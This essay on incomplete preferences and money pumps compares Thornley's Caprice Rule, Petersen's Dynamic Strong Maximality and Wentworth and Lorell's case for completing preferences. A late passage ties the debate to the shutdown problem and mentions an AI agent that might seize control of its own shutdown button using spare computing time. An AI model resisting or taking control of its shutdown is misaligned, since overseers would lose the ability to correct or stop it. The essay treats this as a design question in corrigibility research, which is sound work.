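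1. If the agent preferred X to both Y and Z, it would have taken X. So if it goes on, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X by its lights.
2. Suppose the rule then forbids Y, because the agent prefers X to Y. The agent has to take Z.
3. This would go against a preference only if the agent preferred Y to Z. But then it would prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and by transitivity X to Z.
4. Both Y and Z would then be worse than X, which step 1 ruled out.

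The same reasoning extends to longer sequences. The agent needs to know at the first step which trades will follow, because otherwise it can end up with only forbidden options. If someone unexpectedly took the album away and made the agent choose between the egg less a dollar and the egg less two dollars, the rule would forbid both. The agent would then need a further rule, such as taking the better of the two.

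### Looking ahead as well as back

Thornley's first rule doesn't prevent the loss in the sweetening pump. An agent that refuses the album has turned down only the album, which it doesn't prefer to the plain egg. It hasn't turned down A+, because that offer would have come later.

His Caprice Rule covers this case. He named it after a rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability functions. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule compares whole sequences of trades and rules out any whose result scores no higher than another's on any of the agent's utility functions and lower on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the rest.

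| Offers | Possible results | Results the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Souring pump | A, B, A- | A, B |
| Sweetening pump | A, B, A+ | B, A+ |
| Gustafsson's four offers | egg, egg less 50 cents, egg less a dollar, album, album less 50 cents | egg, album |
| A hundred paid swaps | either prize, less a dollar for each swap | egg, album less a dollar |

If there are finitely many sequences, the rule always leaves at least one to choose. This is because if one sequence rules out a second and the second rules out a third, the first also rules out the third, so sequences cannot rule each other out in a circle. The agent also never has to go against a preference to finish its plan. If, halfway through, it could still reach something it preferred to the planned result, it could have reached that from the beginning too, so the rule would have excluded the plan.

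The agent needs to look at whole sequences of choices because caution at each step isn't always enough. In another of Gustafsson's pumps, the agent first decides which of two later choices to face. One is between the album and A- (the album less a dollar), and the other is between the egg and A-. Either branch could leave the agent with A-, so the agent can't use the principle of caution to choose between them. The Caprice Rule allows the agent to take the first branch and keep the album, or take the second and keep the egg.

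### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formalizes these ideas. An agent is *unexploitable* if no forcing money pump works against it. It is *opportunistic* if no non-forcing one does either, so it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. An *invulnerable* agent is both. The fresh toss agent isn't opportunistic, because it sometimes ends with A- in the souring pump.

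Petersen starts from a rule for single choices that Bradley calls Strong Maximality. The agent first eliminates every option that it ranks strictly below another. It then eliminates any option that it ranks level with an eliminated one, and repeats this step until no such option remains. Suppose the teacher ranks Ann above Bob, ranks Bob and Carol level, and leaves Ann and Carol unranked. Choosing among the three, she eliminates Bob because she prefers Ann, then eliminates Carol because Carol is level with Bob, and so chooses Ann. Bradley proves that the procedure is guaranteed to leave at least one option if and only if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. Petersen assumes this condition instead of full transitivity.

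Dynamic Strong Maximality applies the rule to plans, where a plan settles what the agent will do at every choice it might reach. The agent first narrows its options to plans that are strongly maximal among those still available. It then follows one of these that was not strictly worse than another plan at an earlier point. The second step only chooses among plans the first step allows, so the agent never has to act against a preference. In the souring pump, the agent that has swapped the egg for the album finds both the album and A- acceptable at the second offer. But the plan that leads to A- was worse at the outset than the plan of keeping the egg, so the agent keeps the album.

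Petersen's main results depend on how the agent plans for its later choices. A *naive* chooser picks the plan that is best now and may reconsider at every step. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. If it could make more than one choice at a later point, it solves the whole problem once for each possibility and compares the solutions. A *resolute* chooser picks a plan and sticks to it.

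| Agent | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Takes each offer as it comes | Strong Maximality | No forcing pump works if the agent faces no uncertainty |
| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | No pump works, with or without uncertainty, given a condition on probabilities |
| Sophisticated | Strong Maximality | Some non-forcing pumps may work |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | No pump works, with or without uncertainty |

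The condition in the second row is that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This is true of a coin toss, but it could be false if someone predicted the agent's plans and acted on the prediction. Petersen doesn't give a formal proof for the resolute chooser, since it never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start.

The first result does not require the agent to have foresight. Preferences could force the agent through a pump only if they contained a cycle of weak preferences with at least one strict preference, and Petersen's starting assumption excludes such cycles. The naive chooser is safe because its judgements stay consistent over time. If it finds a plan acceptable now, it will still find the rest of that plan acceptable later, and if it later finds a continuation acceptable, it would have approved of it at the start.

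The teacher's case helps explain the third row. She finds Carol acceptable against Ann alone and against Bob alone, but not when all three are available. Working backwards breaks a large decision into small comparisons of this kind, so an option can be acceptable in every comparison but not overall. The tie-breaking part of Dynamic Strong Maximality fixes this.

These proofs assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout and that it knows the structure of the decision it faces. Under uncertainty, they assume it knows the possible outcomes of chance events and how likely each is, though it may not know which will occur.

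### Why care about an option that has gone?

All these rules make an agent's choice depend on its history. Suppose two agents with the same preferences each hold the album. One received it as a gift, and the other swapped the egg for it. A dealer offers each agent A- for the album. Under Thornley's rule, the first may toss a coin and the second must refuse, although they have the same prize, offer and future.

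Gustafsson thinks this can't be a requirement of rationality. He holds that only what an agent can still reach should matter to its choice, and that an egg it gave up earlier is a sunk cost. He considers the view that an agent that has adopted a plan must follow it unless it prefers not to, which would block his argument for completeness. He objects that the agent may have no reason left to follow the plan. In the pump with four offers, if an agent planned to keep the egg, its only reason not to plan on taking the album less 50 cents was that it could have had the album for free. At the fourth offer, the free album is gone and the agent has no preference between the two options left, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan.

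Gustafsson is probably right that an agent doesn't make a mistake by abandoning the plan at that point, judging only by what it can still get. But sticking to the plan isn't a mistake either. Gustafsson says that following a plan in this way conflicts with his principle only if someone claims that rationality requires it, so an agent can adopt the habit without breaking any rule he defends. Mr S. couldn't do so as easily, because to keep his first post he would eventually have to refuse a trade he preferred to make. The coin-tossing agent needs its plan only where it would otherwise have tossed a coin.

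Whether the agent can count on its own habit remains in dispute. Gustafsson says his argument for caution applies even to an agent that is certain how it will break a later tie. In the four-offer pump, this means that an agent certain it will refuse every trade, and so keep the egg for free, should still pay 50 cents at the start to guard against a choice it knows it won't make. That is hard to accept if the agent has good grounds for its certainty. His case is stronger against an agent that has only resolved to stick to a plan and can't be sure it will.

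### When the agent doesn't know what is coming

John Wentworth, who co-wrote *Why Not Subagents?*, raised a more practical objection to the Caprice Rule. An agent may care about the future and plan for it without knowing which trades it will be able to make. In the pizza example, the two friends deciding whether to swap mushroom for anchovy don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni for the anchovy.

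To avoid the souring loss, the agent only needs to remember that it turned down the egg. It can then refuse A- even if it didn't expect the offer. To avoid the sweetening loss, however, it has to accept the album before it hears about A+.

Thornley replies that an uncertain agent can treat its uncertainty as part of the option. Suppose that if the agent swaps the egg for the album, there is a 50% chance that someone will then offer it A+ for the album. Let p be the probability that it would accept. Swapping the egg gives it A+ with probability ½p and the album with probability 1 - ½p, and it can compare this lottery with the egg. On our two functions, the lottery scores 2 + 1.5p and 4 - p. Whatever p is, the first score is below the egg's 4 and the second is above the egg's 1, so the agent has a gap between the lottery and the egg, and the Caprice Rule lets it keep the egg.

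If the agent decides by tossing a coin, it keeps the egg half the time, and in half of those cases the offer of A+ would have come. So a quarter of the time, it ends with the plain egg when it could have had the egg and a dollar. Thornley doesn't count this as a failure. In his view, an agent that knows which lotteries it can get won't choose one when it prefers another of them. An agent that doesn't know about a later offer loses only as someone does by not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

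Petersen takes a similar view of an agent that doesn't know the second offer might come. It may keep the egg and later regret it. But an agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between the egg and the album could do the same, so the first agent's regret is due to its ignorance of the offer rather than a gap in its preferences.

### Different meanings of "dominated"

Another participant in that exchange objected that keeping the egg is dominated by taking the album and then accepting A+ if anyone offers it, because the second strategy never turns out worse and sometimes turns out better. It ends with A+, which is better than the egg, if the offer comes, and otherwise with the album, which is not worse. The critic would regret being left with the egg after missing A+, even while unable to rank the egg against the album.

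Thornley, by contrast, calls a strategy dominated only if the agent prefers the lottery that another strategy leads to. The critic's best strategy gives an even chance of A+ or the album, which scores 3.5 and 3. The egg scores 4 and 1, so there is a gap between them, and keeping the egg is not dominated. The critic objected that Thornley was bringing in new preferences over lotteries, when everything should follow from preferences over final outcomes. Thornley answered that preferences over lotteries can depend on the probabilities of the outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves.

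Gustafsson's standard is narrower than either. He considers it irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free, but not merely to miss a gain. He excludes missed gains because some endless series of offers would make even an agent with faultless preferences miss one. For example, a dealer might keep offering the agent more money, but take it all back and charge a fee if the agent never stopped accepting. Whenever the agent stops, it could have had more by stopping later.

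| What counts as a loss | Ending with A- in the souring pump | Keeping A when A+ is sure to be available | Keeping A when A+ has a 50% chance of being offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for what one could have kept (Gustafsson) | yes | no | no |
| Choosing a dispreferred lottery (Thornley) | yes | yes | no |
| Another strategy never turns out worse and sometimes better (the critic) | yes | yes | yes |

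The critic's definition counts an unranked outcome as "not worse", the step that led to a cycle of preferences in the earlier example of gambles on one coin. It also goes beyond both of the principles that Francis and Gustafsson contrast. Stochastic Dominance, which they defend, doesn't favour taking the album here, because that strategy has only a 50% chance of yielding something at least as good as the egg. Under Statewise Maximality, which they reject, an agent is permitted not to disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to result in an outcome it disprefers. The agent may therefore take the album but doesn't have to.

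Thornley's example shows how demanding the critic's definition is. Someone can't decide between a career as an accountant and a career as a musician. If she chooses music, there is a tiny chance that she will later be able to switch to the same accounting career with one more dollar in salary. On the critic's definition, starting as an accountant is dominated, so this tiny chance would settle the choice in favour of music. If a guaranteed extra dollar in the accounting salary wouldn't settle her choice, it is hard to see why a small chance of one should.

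## Whether a loss-avoiding agent is a utility maximiser in disguise

An agent that follows the Caprice Rule keeps its preferential gaps and still avoids the losses in the money pumps. *Why Not Subagents?* describes so-called coherence theorems as claiming that a system either maximises some utility function or throws away resources. This agent seems to do neither, but several commenters have replied that it avoids losses only by acting as a utility maximiser would. Whether they are right depends on how much of its behaviour the utility function has to fit.

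### Three kinds of equivalence

An agent could be equivalent to a utility maximiser in any of these ways:

- *Record equivalence*: some utility function fits all the choices in one observed record.
- *Eventual equivalence*: from some point on, one utility function fits whatever the agent does, whichever offers it gets.
- *Full equivalence*: one utility function fits what the agent would do in every situation it might have faced, even if someone returned it to its starting state and made it different offers.

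The function must also preserve the agent's strict preferences, such as its preference for A+ over A, because a function that gave every option the same utility would fit any behaviour.

| Agent | Record | Eventual | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh toss | sometimes, if the record is short | no | no |
| Remembered toss | yes | once its tosses have filled every gap | no |
| Drawn ranking | yes | from the first forced choice | no, since a restarted agent may draw another ranking |

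The fresh toss agent's choices soon stop fitting any utility function. If it tosses once between the egg and the album and once between A+ and the album, its choices contradict each other a quarter of the time. If it tosses five times for each pair, the chance that its choices still fit a ranking is 2(½)⁵ - (½)¹⁰, or about 6%.

Full equivalence comes closest to what completeness requires. Cailloux and Destercke say someone prefers one option to another only if the attraction lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes of context. On their definition, someone with complete preferences doesn't change her choices over time or when something irrelevant changes. An agent fails that condition if it takes the album in one run and the egg in the next because a coin fell differently.

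An agent's choices can also fit a ranking without fitting an expected utility function. Suppose a toss leads the remembered-toss agent to choose the album over the egg, and a later toss leads it to choose a 50% chance of the egg over a 50% chance of the album. These choices form no cycle, so a ranking can fit them, but they violate independence, so no expected utility function can. To become an expected utility maximiser, the agent would have to treat each toss as also settling every preference that follows from it by independence.

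### How choices can fill the gaps

The argument for equivalence begins with the agent's memory. Under Thornley's first rule, the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has turned down. One commenter replied that we should separate how an agent represents its preferences from how it behaves. Internally, this agent has an incomplete ranking and a memory. But after a long enough run, it will have met most of what anyone might offer it, and its preferences will look complete to an observer.

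A comment on *Why Not Subagents?* applied the same idea to the Caprice Rule. The commenter argued that whenever the agent decides between options it has no preference between, it adds a preference and everything that follows from it. On this view, the agent will still complete its ranking, but lazily, like a program that computes a value only when it is needed.

The remembered toss agent does this with few tosses. Ten unranked options form 45 pairs and have 3,628,800 possible rankings. Each fair toss supplies one bit, and specifying one of the rankings takes at most log₂(3,628,800), or about 21.8, bits. So whatever order the questions come in, the agent tosses fewer than 22 times on average before its ranking is complete. A thousand unranked options form 499,500 pairs, but the agent would toss at most about 8,530 times on average.

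But neither of Thornley's rules stores results in this way. If an agent swaps the egg for the album at no cost, both rules let it swap back later. Thornley accepted that the agent's preferences move towards completion, but answered that they would be complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen. He didn't need to accept that they move towards completion, because under either rule a free swap doesn't settle the agent's next choice between the egg and the album.

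The rules do settle some choices. After swapping the egg for the album, the agent reliably refuses A-. Another commenter asked how a policy of always choosing the album over A- differs from preferring the album to A-. Thornley replied that it depends on what "prefer" means. If it means choosing reliably, there is no difference. But a stricter definition could also require the agent to take every opportunity to shift probability from A- to the album.

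In the two utility functions used earlier, the egg scores 4 and 1, the album scores 2 and 4, and each dollar adds 1 to both scores. Suppose the agent has swapped the egg for the album, and someone offers it a lottery that gives A- with probability q and the album otherwise. The lottery scores 2 + q and 4 - 4q. Thornley's first rule forbids it only if the agent ranks it below the egg, which requires q to be at least 75%. An agent that really preferred the album to A- would refuse the lottery for any q above zero.

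A commenter objected that this leaves the agent open to money pumps that use lotteries. The agent could start with the egg and end up with A- almost three quarters of the time. By Thornley's standard it hasn't lost, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the lottery. But if it had instead tossed a weighted coin at the start, keeping the egg with probability q and otherwise taking the album, it would have had the same chance of the album, and the plain egg instead of A-. An agent that considered this plan would refuse the lottery, and its behaviour would look more like a preference for the album.

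### A detour or a contradiction

The critic who disagreed with Thornley about the meaning of "dominated" later came to think that an agent following the Caprice Rule finds the plans that no other plan beats, picks one at random and carries it out without reconsidering. This protects the agent from money pumps, but it also seemed to the critic to make the agent's behaviour indistinguishable from that of an agent with complete preferences.

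Thornley's counterexample is an agent that trades the egg for the album, trades the album back for the egg, and then declines to trade the egg for B+, the album plus a dollar. The first trade suggests that it ranks the album at least as high as the egg, and the second suggests the reverse. An agent with complete preferences would then have to value them equally, so it would accept B+. The critic replied that a utility maximiser might like the egg best and still make both trades, since it need not reach its goal by the shortest route.

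The critic's reply works if the agent knew the whole sequence of offers when it made the first trade. But suppose each offer came as a surprise. The agent then gave up the egg expecting to keep the album, which it wouldn't have done if it liked the egg best. No complete ranking fits its three decisions, although it ended with the egg it started with and never turned down anything it preferred to the egg. An agent can therefore avoid loss even when no utility function fits its record.

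A defender of the utility function could describe the options in more detail. Wentworth's earlier post *Why Subagents?* considers a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Treating "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states removes the dependence on history. But it also introduces a new pair of options without a preference, because Wentworth argues that the traveller can't have a preference between two states if it can't go directly from one to the other. If every history produced a different option, any record of choices would fit some utility function.

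Thornley accepts a weaker form of equivalence. In any single decision problem, an observer can interpret a loss-avoiding agent as ranking all the unbeaten options equally and above the rest. But the interpretation changes with the problem. The album must rank equally with the egg when the agent chooses between those two, and equally with A+ when it chooses between the album and A+. No single utility function allows both.

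### Plans for offers that may not come

The two problems become one if the agent knows in advance that it may face either. Suppose the executor will toss a fair coin to decide whether to offer the agent a choice between the egg and the album or a choice between A+ and the album. The agent can plan for both offers, although it will get only one.

| If offered A or B | If offered A+ or B | Scores of the plan | Does the Caprice Rule allow it? | Ranking that fits |
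|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | 4.5 and 1.5 | yes | A+ ≻ A ≻ B |
| B | A+ | 3.5 and 3 | yes | A+ ≻ B ≻ A |
| B | B | 2 and 4 | yes | B ≻ A+ ≻ A |
| A | B | 3 and 2.5 | no | none |

The excluded plan gives the agent an even chance of the egg or the album. Independence implies that the agent prefers the plan in the second row, which gives it an even chance of A+ or the album. So the rule excludes only the plan that fits no ranking.

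Planning to toss a fresh coin is also a mistake here. The agent would get the album half the time, A+ a quarter of the time and the plain egg a quarter of the time. The plan in the second row offers the same chance of the album but replaces the plain egg with A+, so tossing afresh costs the agent 25 cents on average, even though it has a gap between the prizes on both menus.

This result holds generally if there are finitely many plans and the agent's options include plans that involve tossing its own coins. On a graph with the two scores as axes, the plans and their mixtures fill a polygon. A plan that no other beats lies on the polygon's upper right edge, so it maximises some weighted average of the two functions. The agent then chooses as a maximiser of that average would in every situation to which it gave some chance.

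An agent that can't use a coin may still make a choice that maximises no weighted average of the two functions. For example, the painting scores 2.7 on both functions. The agent prefers neither the egg nor the album to the painting, so the Caprice Rule allows it to choose the painting from the three. But every weighted average ranks the egg or the album above the painting.

A loss-avoiding agent that foresees all its possible offers behaves much like one that picks a ranking of its options at random when it chooses its plan.

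### Permitted, required and chosen

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* addresses the worry that an agent's choices will gradually complete its preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling, meaning that the set of options the agent may take shrinks as it makes more choices. Petersen's reply, written with Eric Chen, relies on Bradley's distinction between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent actually chooses.

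In the souring pump, for example, the agent reliably refuses A- after the swap, but A- was never among the acceptable results, so the swap removes nothing from that set. Petersen likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still picked its direction arbitrarily.

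In a comment on the post, Wentworth objected that this just moves all the completion to the beginning. The agent somehow picks one of several candidate plans and then acts as though it had complete preferences. Completion still takes place, he argued, even if it isn't known beforehand which preferences these will be. He added that the difference between what is required and what the agent actually chooses didn't matter for his purposes.

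Petersen answered that the agent may take the album from a menu of A, A+ and the album, and take A+ from the same menu the next time. Anyone who inferred from the first choice that the agent preferred the album would predict the second choice wrongly.

The table of plans shows that Wentworth is right about a run in which the agent foresees its offers, because the plan it picks fits a ranking. But before the agent picks, its preferences allow three plans and require none of them, so Petersen is right about the agent at that stage. The agent has record equivalence and behaves like a utility maximiser while its plan lasts, but it doesn't have full equivalence. Whether that counts as a disguise depends on whether one wants to predict the rest of a run or how the agent would act if it started again.

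### When unforeseen options appear

An agent can't plan for an offer it has never considered. Suppose it takes the album over the egg and assigns zero probability to any further offer. Then someone offers it A- for the album, and it has no preference between these two options either. If it reliably refuses A- because it could have kept the egg, its earlier choice has settled a comparison that its preferences leave open. Petersen accepts that this is a case of gradual completion.

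The post's results limit how far the process can go. They assume there are no chance events and that the agent is a naive chooser, free to reconsider its plan at every step.

1. If the new part of the problem brings no new options, the agent's choice stays as arbitrary as it was before.
2. If new options appear, the agent follows an extended version of Dynamic Strong Maximality, which tells it not to pick anything if it knew it could have had something better earlier. Its choice still stays arbitrary as long as it can't compare any of the available options with one another and none is worse than another option it has met.
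3. Sort the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class, but no two options from different classes. However the problem grows, there are at least as many options between which the agent's choice stays arbitrary as there are classes.

The third result protects the best options in each class. Its proof requires transitive preferences, whereas Petersen's results about foreseen offers do not. The proof also requires comparability to be transitive, so if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it must be able to compare X with Z.

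With A-, A, A+ and the album, there are two classes, and the best options are A+ and the album. If the agent turns down A+ for the album, it will later refuse to trade the album for A or A-, because it could have had A+. Only its choice between A+ and the album stays open. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents the result as an upper limit on how complete the agent's preferences become, but the proof gives a minimum number of options that stay open, which would still be two with a hundred versions of the egg.

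Once the agent has turned down A+, its choices among these four options fit a utility function that ranks A+ and the album equally and the other eggs below both. So its arbitrary choice between A+ and the album is evidence against indifference only if it still chooses arbitrarily when another dollar is added to the egg.

Our agent fails the condition on comparability once larger sums are on offer. It prefers the egg with three dollars to the album and can compare that egg with the plain one, but it can't compare the plain egg with the album. So the bound doesn't apply to gaps that enough money would close. It better suits the artificial agents that Thornley wants to build, because no improvement is supposed to close their gap between short and long runs.

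Petersen also notes that the argument for the case where the agent foresees its offers is conceptual rather than formal. Petersen leaves cases that combine chance events with unforeseen options for later work.

### Does the gap show in behaviour?

Wentworth came to think that he and Petersen were talking about different preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a rule determines an agent's choices from its preferences. An observer who infers preferences from those choices may arrive at a different set. Wentworth asked whether gradual completion fills the gaps in these revealed preferences, even if it leaves the original ones unchanged.

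He asked because of the shutdown problem. He wanted an agent that would never spend resources to cause or prevent its own shutdown, but would spend them to get better results whether or not it was shut down. He argued that if the agent has such opportunities to spend across enough pairs of outcomes, this behaviour requires a revealed gap, which no standard expected utility maximiser can have.

Petersen replied that an agent's choices seldom settle what its preferences are, and that under uncertainty its choices also depend on its beliefs. Wentworth agreed that this is usually true, but thought the behaviour he wanted was specific enough to rule out any complete set of preferences.

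Thornley had used a similar test in the earlier exchange. The test is whether an agent will pay a tiny amount to shift probability from the album to the egg, or from the egg to B+. The agent ranks B+ above the album, so if its preferences were complete, it would also have to rank either the egg above the album or B+ above the egg. It would then pay a small enough amount for at least one of the shifts, whereas an agent with a gap can refuse both.

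But an agent that avoids every foreseeable loss can't always refuse both. Suppose it has an even chance of getting the egg or the album, and knows it will receive one of two equally likely offers. For a cent, it can swap a 10% chance of the album for a 10% chance of the egg, or swap a 10% chance of the egg for a 10% chance of B+. If it plans to accept whichever offer comes, its overall chance of the egg stays the same, and a 5% chance of the album becomes a 5% chance of B+. That change is worth 5 cents and costs 1 cent. Refusing both offers scores 3 and 2.5, while accepting both scores 3.04 and 2.54, so the Caprice Rule forbids the agent to refuse both.

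A third participant in the discussion of Petersen's post had made this point in general terms, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences can gain resources by making trades between the possible completions of those preferences, without doing worse by any of them. Petersen objected that an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality has no such gains left to make. The participant replied that this is because the agent already acts as if it had made the trades. The example with the two offers supports that reply. But if each offer came as a surprise, the agent could refuse both without breaking the rule, which would reveal the gap.

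The exchange did not settle Wentworth's main crux, which was whether the gap would show in a capable agent's behaviour in a rich environment. Petersen thought the results gave reason for optimism, but had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it combined Dynamic Strong Maximality with Thornley's other conditions. A later commenter told Thornley that replacing the rule inside the agent isn't enough, because the preferences an observer infers might still be complete.

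Thornley answered that his proposal might not need every gap to last. Gradual completion turns gaps into strict preferences but doesn't overturn strict preferences that the agent already has. If resisting shutdown always uses resources that the agent could have put to better use, a suitably trained agent will already strictly prefer not to resist. Another commenter doubted that resisting always uses such resources, since an agent with spare computing time might be able to take control of its shutdown button without giving anything up.

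## Whether the agent would settle its preferences in advance

An agent can keep the gaps in its preferences and still avoid every loss it foresees. But it might do better, by its own preferences, if it settled some comparisons before any offers arrived. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that it would, and that it therefore has an incentive to fill the gaps. Four years earlier, Wentworth had seen nothing wrong with an agent that refuses to trade between options it can't rank.

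This section uses the letters from their post. A is the plain egg, B is the egg with a dollar (previously A+) and C is the album (previously B). The agent prefers B to A and has no preference between A and C or between B and C.

### Giving up vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell's agent keeps what it has when it has no preference, like two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. Their vetoes stop them from trading mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before any offers come, they could sign a contract to give up their vetoes.

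This could be a bad deal for the friend who likes C best. If offers to swap C for B are much more common than offers to swap A for C, the pair will end up with C less often than before. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use a random draw, made when the friends sign the contract, to determine which vetoes they give up. Wentworth and Lorell set the probabilities so that C is exactly as likely as it would have been without the contract. The only overall change is that some of A's probability moves to B, which both friends prefer to A.

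Such probabilities exist whenever both trades have some chance of coming up:

1. Suppose the agent accepted both trades every time, and compare C's probability with what it was before the contract.
2. If C has become less likely, let the agent go on accepting every A-to-C trade but accept fewer C-to-B trades. If it accepted no C-to-B trades at all, C would be more likely than before the contract. C's probability changes smoothly in between, so at some rate of acceptance it is exactly what it was.
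3. If C has become more likely, let the agent go on accepting every C-to-B trade and accept fewer A-to-C trades, until C's probability is again what it was.

### The contract in numbers

Suppose the agent starts with A half the time and with C half the time, and gets at most one offer. If it starts with A, it has a 0.2 chance of being offered a swap for C. If it starts with C, it has a 0.6 chance of being offered a swap for B. The last two columns use the two utility functions from earlier sections. The first assigns 4 to A, 5 to B and 2 to C, and the second assigns 1 to A, 2 to B and 4 to C.

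| What the agent does | A | B | C | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps what it has | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Accepts A-to-C always, C-to-B a third of the time | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Tosses a coin for each trade | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 3.35 | 2.35 |
| Accepts A-to-C always, C-to-B two thirds of the time | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Accepts both always | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

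An agent never gets B if it keeps what it has. If it gave up both vetoes completely, it would get B 30% of the time, but it would get C only 30% of the time, and its score on u₂ would fall from 2.5 to 2.2. The random contract in the second row avoids this drop. The first trade replaces a 10% chance of the egg with a 10% chance of the album. The second replaces a 10% chance of the album with a 10% chance of the egg and a dollar. The agent gains ten cents on average and is as likely as before to end up with the album.

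After the draw, the agent either ranks B above C and C above A, or has no preference between B and C but prefers both to A. In both cases, the earlier proof about level classes shows that it has a utility function over the three options. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with such gaps are unstable, because the agent can improve on them by committing, whereas an agent with a utility function can't.

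### The coin-tossing agent can gain too

Their post is about an agent that keeps what it has, but the argument also applies to one that tosses a coin. The coin-tossing agent accepts each trade half the time, which gives the third row of the table. If it instead accepted every A-to-C trade and two thirds of the C-to-B trades, it would get C as often as before and would exchange a 5% chance of A for a 5% chance of B, gaining five cents on average.

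The same method works for any agent that sometimes refuses each of the two trades. It can raise both acceptance rates, in proportions that leave C's probability unchanged, until it always accepts one of the trades. After that, no commitment of this kind can improve its position.

An agent that completes its ranking at random can still miss the gain, which comes from choosing the right mixture of rankings. Suppose the agent draws a ranking at the start, with the album equally likely to be above both eggs or below both. If the album is on top, the agent accepts every A-to-C trade and no C-to-B trades, and if the album is at the bottom, it does the reverse. Over both possibilities it accepts each trade half the time, so its chances are the same as the coin-tosser's. By the preferences it had before the draw, it would have done better with a different distribution, such as putting the album between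 the two eggs with probability two thirds and on top with probability one third, which gives the fourth row.

### What foresight already achieves

Thornley replied that an agent following the Caprice Rule makes this shift without a contract, because it accepts the first trade so that it can make the second.

That works if the same agent gets both offers, but in the example with numbers it gets at most one. If it plans after learning that it has the egg, it sees only a possible swap for the album, and it has no preference about that. To make the gain, it has to plan before it knows what it will start with. At that point, keeping whatever it gets scores 3 and 2.5, while the plan in the second row scores 3.1 and 2.6, so the Caprice Rule forbids keeping.

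The agent must also carry out its plan when an offer comes, even though it then has no preference between accepting and refusing. This commitment covers only a known set of possible offers and doesn't change the agent's preferences. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) relies on the same ability to stick to a plan when he argues that money pumps give an agent no reason to complete its preferences in advance. He adds that even if sticking to the plan is irrational, someone designing an artificial agent only needs to know whether the agent can do so, which it clearly can.

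Wentworth and Lorell accept that the agent in their argument is inconsistent, because it ignores the future when it trades but signs a contract entirely for the sake of future trades. They suggest that the argument could still apply to a short-sighted agent if a designer, evolution or a training process had optimised its preferences in advance. Thornley grants that such a designer might want to fill the gaps in the agent's preferences. But the argument would then be about the designer's reasons, and a designer who wants the gaps can leave them in. He argues that the agent itself has no reason to fill them, because if it foresees the trades it can make the gain by planning, and if it doesn't foresee them it never finds out what it missed.

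Wentworth and Lorell also consider letting the agent account for each option's value in later trades. Mushroom pizza, for example, would be more valuable if many vegetarians were offering sausage for it. These values change with time and new information, so the agent could come to regret fixing its preferences in advance. Suppose it signs the contract in the second row, and the chance of an A-to-C offer turns out to be 0.6 instead of 0.2. It ends up with A 20% of the time, B 10% and C 70%, which scores 2.7 and 3.2. Keeping what it had would still score 3 and 2.5, so the contract is no longer an improvement by the agent's own preferences. Accepting both trades every time would now score 3.3 and 2.8.

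Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that the agent commit to a policy that can change as it learns. But this weakens the conclusion that the agent would complete its preferences. A commenter on the post pointed out that the agent would revise the completed ranking whenever its expectations about trade changed, but its original ranking, including the gaps, would stay the same. The agent would have no reason to protect any particular completion.

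### Two opposite money pumps

Thornley also gives an example in which a commitment doesn't make a loss any less likely. A designer expects a short-sighted agent to face one of two money pumps, each with probability one half. Both begin with a choice between the egg and the album. In one, taking the album leads to an offer of the egg with a dollar, and in the other, taking the egg leads to an offer of the album with a dollar.

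The agent loses if it takes the egg in the first of these pumps or the album in the second, because it ends up with a plain prize when it could have had the same prize and a dollar. If it takes the egg with probability p, its chance of losing is

½p + ½(1-p) = ½.

The designer can commit the agent to the egg or to the album, but this changes only p. If the pump in which taking the album avoids a loss had probability 0.6, committing the agent to the album would lower the chance of a loss to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight.

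Thornley's example shows that settling the first choice may not help, but committing to accept the later trades still would. If the agent tosses a coin at every choice, it ends up with the plain egg three eighths of the time, the plain album three eighths of the time, and each prize with a dollar one eighth of the time. If it tosses only for the first choice and accepts every later offer, it gets each of the four results a quarter of the time. This moves one eighth of the probability from the plain egg to the egg with a dollar, and another eighth from the plain album to the album with a dollar. The agent gains 25 cents on average, although its chance of a loss, as Thornley counts losses, is still one half. His example therefore doesn't refute Wentworth and Lorell's claim that the agent can shift probability towards what it prefers.

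### Trades that never come

The gain depends on how often each trade is offered. In the original example, A-to-C offers can move at most 10% of the probability to C, so a keeper can move at most 10% from A to B while leaving C's probability unchanged. If the chance of an A-to-C offer were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the average gain would be one cent. Without such offers, there would be no gain.

Irreversible choices are an extreme case. One commenter imagined that the two friends from the pizza example had to choose between three outcomes. In two of them, the second friend is dead and the first is either free or in prison. In the third, the first friend is dead and the second is alive. Both friends might prefer the outcome in which the first is free to the one in which he or she is in prison, but they might have no joint preference between either of these and the third outcome. Under the pizza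 contract, they would trade the prison outcome for the third outcome, and then trade that for the one in which the first friend is free. Each trade is impossible because it would require bringing a dead friend back to life.

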